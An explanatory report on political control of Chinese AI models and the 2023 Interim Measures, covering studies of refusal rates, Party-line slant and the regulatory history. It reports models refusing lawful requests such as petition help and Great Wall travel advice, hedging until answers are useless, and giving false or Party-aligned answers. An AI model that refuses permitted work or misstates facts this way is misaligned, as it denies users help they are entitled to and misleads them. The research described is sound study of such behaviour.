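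In 2026 China's National Data Administration published a plan to make the country a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. The plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields and for sharing them worldwide. It also calls for experts to do more of the data labelling and proposes university courses in labelling. The fields include scientific research, manufacturing and self-driving vehicles, and much of the plan is therefore about making Chinese AI more capable rather than more orthodox.

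### How Chinese models handle politics

Chinese law requires public AI services to keep to the Party's values, and Chinese models refuse political questions more often than American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause.

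Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

A difference between countries' models could have many causes, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared how each model answered the same requests set in different places. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four current Chinese models, asked in English, refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example,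 offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

American models showed the same pattern, but more weakly, refusing 23 per cent of the China requests and none of the foreign ones. On a separate set of harmful requests, there was no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models single out politics more than American ones do. The difference between refusals of China requests and foreign ones is therefore better evidence of political control than a general comparison of refusal rates.

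Counting refusals can also miss softer forms of control. Liu and colleagues found that the models sent users to official channels, or hedged until the answer was of little help, in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) directly measured slant in Kimi K2 Thinking's answers, which agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published an evaluation in which DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. Both bodies belong to a government that is competing with China over AI, but their results agree with the academic studies.

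It is less clear how firmly this control is built in. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on sensitive Chinese topics differently from a group of mostly Western models, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. That suggests some of the control came from the service around the model. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's line.

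### What control costs

Political control doesn't seem to have made Chinese models much worse at other things. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 per cent on a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. It was further behind on software and hacking tasks, but nothing links that gap to censorship.

Censoring a model can also make it refuse harmless questions that come close to a forbidden subject. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

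Control can also hinder the Party's own aims. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused 54 per cent of requests to help organise people in support of the government, but only 24 per cent of requests to express support without organising anyone. Zhao Weidong wants AI to spread "positive energy", but these models often refuse to help people organise in support of the government.

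Li Chunyan's hope that AI can help officials recognise ideological problems faces a similar difficulty. When the team asked the models only to label requests by how far they would help people organise, ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always on requests about political organising in China. The other three labelled everything and correctly recognised 95 per cent of the simple criticism as posing no risk of organised action, though the Chinese models had refused to write 42 per cent of such criticism. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese censors have traditionally left some criticism online because leaders can learn from it what is going wrong. Leaders get no such information when a model refuses to write the criticism.

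### Training on American models' answers

Chinese developers also depend on American models for training data. Pierson and Wang report that Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, told them that one reason is a shortage of usable data, because departments and companies in China keep their data to themselves.

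By the Party School writers' reasoning, a Chinese model trained on answers from Claude or ChatGPT should absorb some of those models' values. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting only answers on non-political subjects, such as mathematics or programming, or by later training the new model to refuse political questions.

Evidence suggests that models distilled from Chinese models sometimes, but not always, inherit their political behaviour. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a contrary case in which a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

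Distillation also complicates Li Shenglong's demand for technological independence. A Chinese company can keep running a distilled model on its own servers even if an American company cuts off access. But if it needs answers from newer American models to improve its next version, losing access could still slow it down.

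## How is this writing connected to the 2023 Interim Measures?

Chinese models refuse political questions partly because their providers are responsible for the answers under Chinese law. The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and approved a revised text on 23 May. It issued the Measures jointly with six other government bodies, including the ministries of education and public security. The Measures are dated 10 July, were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

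### What the Measures require

Article 9 of the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), makes a chatbot's provider legally responsible for its output, even though no person writes it. In the English version on the legal database AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content". A provider is any organisation or person offering the service to the public, so a small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is responsible too.

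The table matches the worries of Party School and related writers to the articles that address them. The draft's wording comes from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

| Worry | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rival values | Generated content must reflect core socialist values | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values (Article 4) |
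| False information | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable; false and harmful information that other laws ban remains forbidden (Article 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data in these respects (Article 7) |
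| AI content that passes for real | Providers must label images, videos and other content | The same (Article 12) |
| Influence on public opinion | Every public service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people need them (Article 17) |
| Dependence on foreign technology | The state supports home-grown algorithms and frameworks | The state also supports home-grown chips and shared platforms for training data (Article 6) |
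| Foreign chatbots | No separate article | The Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies act against foreign services that break the rules (Article 20) |

Article 4 also lists banned content, including incitement to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or split the country. Much of this list applies whether or not a statement is true, which is consistent with Tang Aijun's view of ideological threats.

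The Measures contain less about the training corpus, which is where the Party writers' argument begins. Article 7 requires lawful sources but doesn't require the text to be Chinese or to agree with the Party. A developer who took its call for "diversity" literally would even include opinions that the Party rejects. Article 8 requires companies to give data labellers clear rules, check samples of their work and train them to respect the law. Under Article 19, officials can ask where the training data came from, how much there is and how staff labelled it. These articles let the state see the selecting and labelling that worry Liu Weibing, but the political demands apply mainly to what the model produces. Zou, a legal scholar in Sydney, and Zhang, a journalism scholar in Beijing, also read the Measures as dealing mainly with the safety and security of content.

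Article 6 of the Interim Measures contained much of what Li Shenglong proposed two years later. It supports Chinese innovation in chips and basic software, and it encourages international exchanges and a Chinese role in writing international rules.

### What changed after the draft

The final text is considerably milder than the draft. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the draft's requirement for training data potentially impossible to meet, because developers collect text from millions of websites. The draft's Chinese wording required providers to be "able to guarantee" (能够保证) the truth and accuracy of their data, so a company could arguably have broken the rule if its corpus included a few false web pages. Under the final wording, a company breaks the rule only if it fails to take effective measures.

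Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun (2023) compared the two texts and found other deletions. The regulators dropped a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and an article requiring users to give their real names. Companies still face penalties under older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and regulators can suspend a service.

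Article 2 of the final Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development", 2023), Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun credited the exemption to public comments. They expected it to make compliance much easier during research and to reassure companies that wanted to use AI internally.

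The change may be smaller than English readers think. DigiChina's translation applies the draft to research and development and, separately, to public services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that a similar translation is misleading, because the Chinese sentence makes service to the public a condition for the whole rule. On their reading, the draft did not cover research that stayed in the laboratory. It left other cases unclear, such as a model licensed to one company for its own staff, and the final text settled that case.

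The regulators made some provisions stricter. They added harm to the country's image to the list of banned content and introduced Article 20 on foreign services. Article 20 had little immediate effect on access to ChatGPT. Sun and Zeng note that most people in China already couldn't reach such services before the draft came out, because either the companies or the Chinese government had blocked them. Article 20 gave officials a specific legal basis for the blocking they were already doing.

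### How much did ChatGPT change?

Zeng Jinghan (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind the United States and about ideological and regime security. In Zeng's account, China responded by regulating generative AI to keep order at home while building up its own technology.

The dates support only part of this argument. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for content that AI generates or alters, were in draft by January 2022. Regulators signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They covered text as well as images and sound. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) shows that they already required providers to "adhere to the correct political direction", review users' prompts and the program's output, and label content that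 might mislead people. They also required a security assessment for services whose content might affect the nation's image, so that concern also predated July 2023.

Sheehan traces this kind of rule back to a dispute over a news app. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that the company's app Toutiao, which chose stories by algorithm, needed no editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its users values. People's Daily replied the same month that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang publicly apologised. With Toutiao, the Party no longer had a person to hold responsible for giving a story prominence. Article 9 of the Interim Measures addresses the same problem for chatbots.

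ChatGPT does explain why China needed another regulation so soon. The officials who wrote the deep synthesis rules were thinking mostly of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. A label can warn people about a fake video, but it does little about a political opinion in a chatbot's answer. The rules also covered only online services. The Cyberspace Administration therefore had a new draft less than five months after ChatGPT's release, with much more on text and training data. Zeng's argument holds for the timing and these additions, but the demand for political conformity predates ChatGPT.

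### How ideas reach the regulators

In Sheehan's account, Chinese AI rules come from a long exchange among regulators, scholars, companies and journalists. Xi Jinping and other leaders set general priorities and have left most of the detail to others, though nobody will propose something that contradicts those priorities. The Cyberspace Administration knows how to control content but has less expertise in AI and AI law, so it consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation. It then circulates a draft among its own bureaus and other ministries, invites public comment and revises the text. Carnegie Endowment (2025) research also treats the ministries as the main decision-makers, while giving weight to the worldwide debate about AI.

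Sheehan describes two cases in which an outside text clearly influenced regulation. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to ride through red lights. The article, which drew on research by Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and others, caused a public outcry. A year later the Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers whose hours and pay are set by an algorithm, although labour rights were largely outside the agency's usual work. Advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for these protections.

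The other case is the term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent proposed in a May 2020 report as a less alarming alternative to "deepfakes". Chinese state media had never used the term before then. Regulators later adopted it for their rules, but Sheehan couldn't establish exactly how it reached them.

Outsiders also seem to have influenced the Interim Measures. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars asked the regulators to limit security assessments to services that really could influence opinion or mobilise people, and the final Article 17 does so. Industry representatives and lawyers doubted that anyone could guarantee the truth of training data, and the final version dropped that requirement. The regulators may have had other reasons, but in both cases the objections came before the change and match it closely.

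An official question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists Xi's instructions and the Party centre's decisions as the first reason for the Measures. It quotes Xi telling a Politburo meeting on 28 April 2023 to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The Cyberspace Administration had published its draft seventeen days earlier, so Xi's remark can't have prompted it. The remark may have encouraged the regulators to soften the draft, though, since two of the three instructions favour development.

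### Where the Party School fits in

The research bodies and scholars Sheehan names as prominent in China's debate on AI rules include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a think tank under the industry ministry), an institute at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. None of those named is from the Central Party School. The list is not complete, and the detailed study covers the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis rather than the Interim Measures. Still, the regulators mostly sought technical and legal help, and a specialist in Party theory would have told them what they already knew.

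The dates also make it less likely that the school's published articles shaped the Measures. The known Study Times articles on ChatGPT and similar programs, and Li Shenglong's article in Red Flag, all came out after regulators approved the text of the Measures in May 2023. University scholars were writing about ChatGPT and "ideological infiltration" by February 2023, before the draft Measures, but no one has shown that the Party School prompted this concern.

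Tang's essays of 2019 and 2022 are early enough to have influenced the Measures, and both touch on technology. But neither contains anything distinctive enough to recognise in a later rule, as Tencent's term and the protection for couriers are. Tang's most specific proposal, an early-warning system for ideology, is not in the Measures. The 2022 article also appeared eight months after the Cyberspace Administration published its deep synthesis draft.

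Party School scholars also advise leaders in private. An internal report on ChatGPT could have reached the regulators in early 2023 without becoming public, but there is no evidence that one did.

A second explanation is that the articles were meant to justify the rules after they were issued. Party media often publish such articles, which Sheehan distinguishes from those that prepare the ground for a new policy. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the contents mostly aren't. None of the known articles has the Measures as its main subject. Li Shenglong complains that the law keeps falling behind the technology, which would be an unlikely way to defend a law already in force. Zhao urges officials to strengthen "value guidance over algorithms" without presenting this as a description of existing rules, though rules to that effect had existed since 2021.

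Shared Party doctrine explains the similarities better. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Those phrases and Zhao's article both echo Xi's 2019 instruction on algorithms. Xi also required both Party schools and official media to bear the Party's surname, so the school and the media that the Cyberspace Administration oversees had the same instruction years before ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration is itself a Party office, so it can learn the doctrine without reading the school's articles.

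The doctrine has also changed little. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments on the April 2025 study session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University found the official account strikingly consistent with earlier messages. The account didn't mention generative AI or large language models. Xi asked for safe, reliable and controllable AI in 2018 and repeated the phrase in 2025. Two writers who start from such phrases will sound alike even if neither has read the other, so shared vocabulary can't show that one influenced the other.

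### The rules after 2023

Much of the Measures' practical effect comes from later standards and from how officials apply Article 17. The algorithm filing began as a simple registration. Sheehan reports that regulators then began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made the filing more like a licence.

In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published draft tests that models would have to pass before filing. Less than 4 per cent of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The final version, published in February 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and keeps the 90 per cent pass rate. In separate tests, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought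 to answer. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall would count as a failure if the question were among those a model ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025.

These tests deal with the corpus much more directly than the Measures do. The 2024 standard also requires developers who use foreign text to combine it with Chinese text, which partly addresses the fear of Western training data. The known Party School articles don't propose a test bank or a pass rate. Li Shenglong recommended red-teaming and ethical review in June 2025, more than a year after developers began working with the test requirements.

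Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's data. These rules also have earlier origins outside the Party School, since the Cyberspace Administration first required labels on some AI-made video and audio in November 2019. Li Chunyan wanted a different safeguard, with editors checking AI-generated material more strictly before publication.

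On 27 December 2025 the regulator published draft measures, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, on AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It took comments until 25 January 2026. The Party School articles known abroad express concern about what a chatbot will teach people to believe, but hardly any about whether people will become attached to it.

Li Shenglong's clearest legal request was for laws specifically on AI. China's cabinet, the State Council, had announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a national AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear in 2023 or 2024. None had appeared by the start of 2026. Instead, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since 1 January 2026, supports research and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring.

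This change came after Li's article, but Xi had already asked for faster work on AI laws at the April 2025 study session. In DigiChina's collection, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, were unsure whether even Xi's words would speed up the work much, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed plans.
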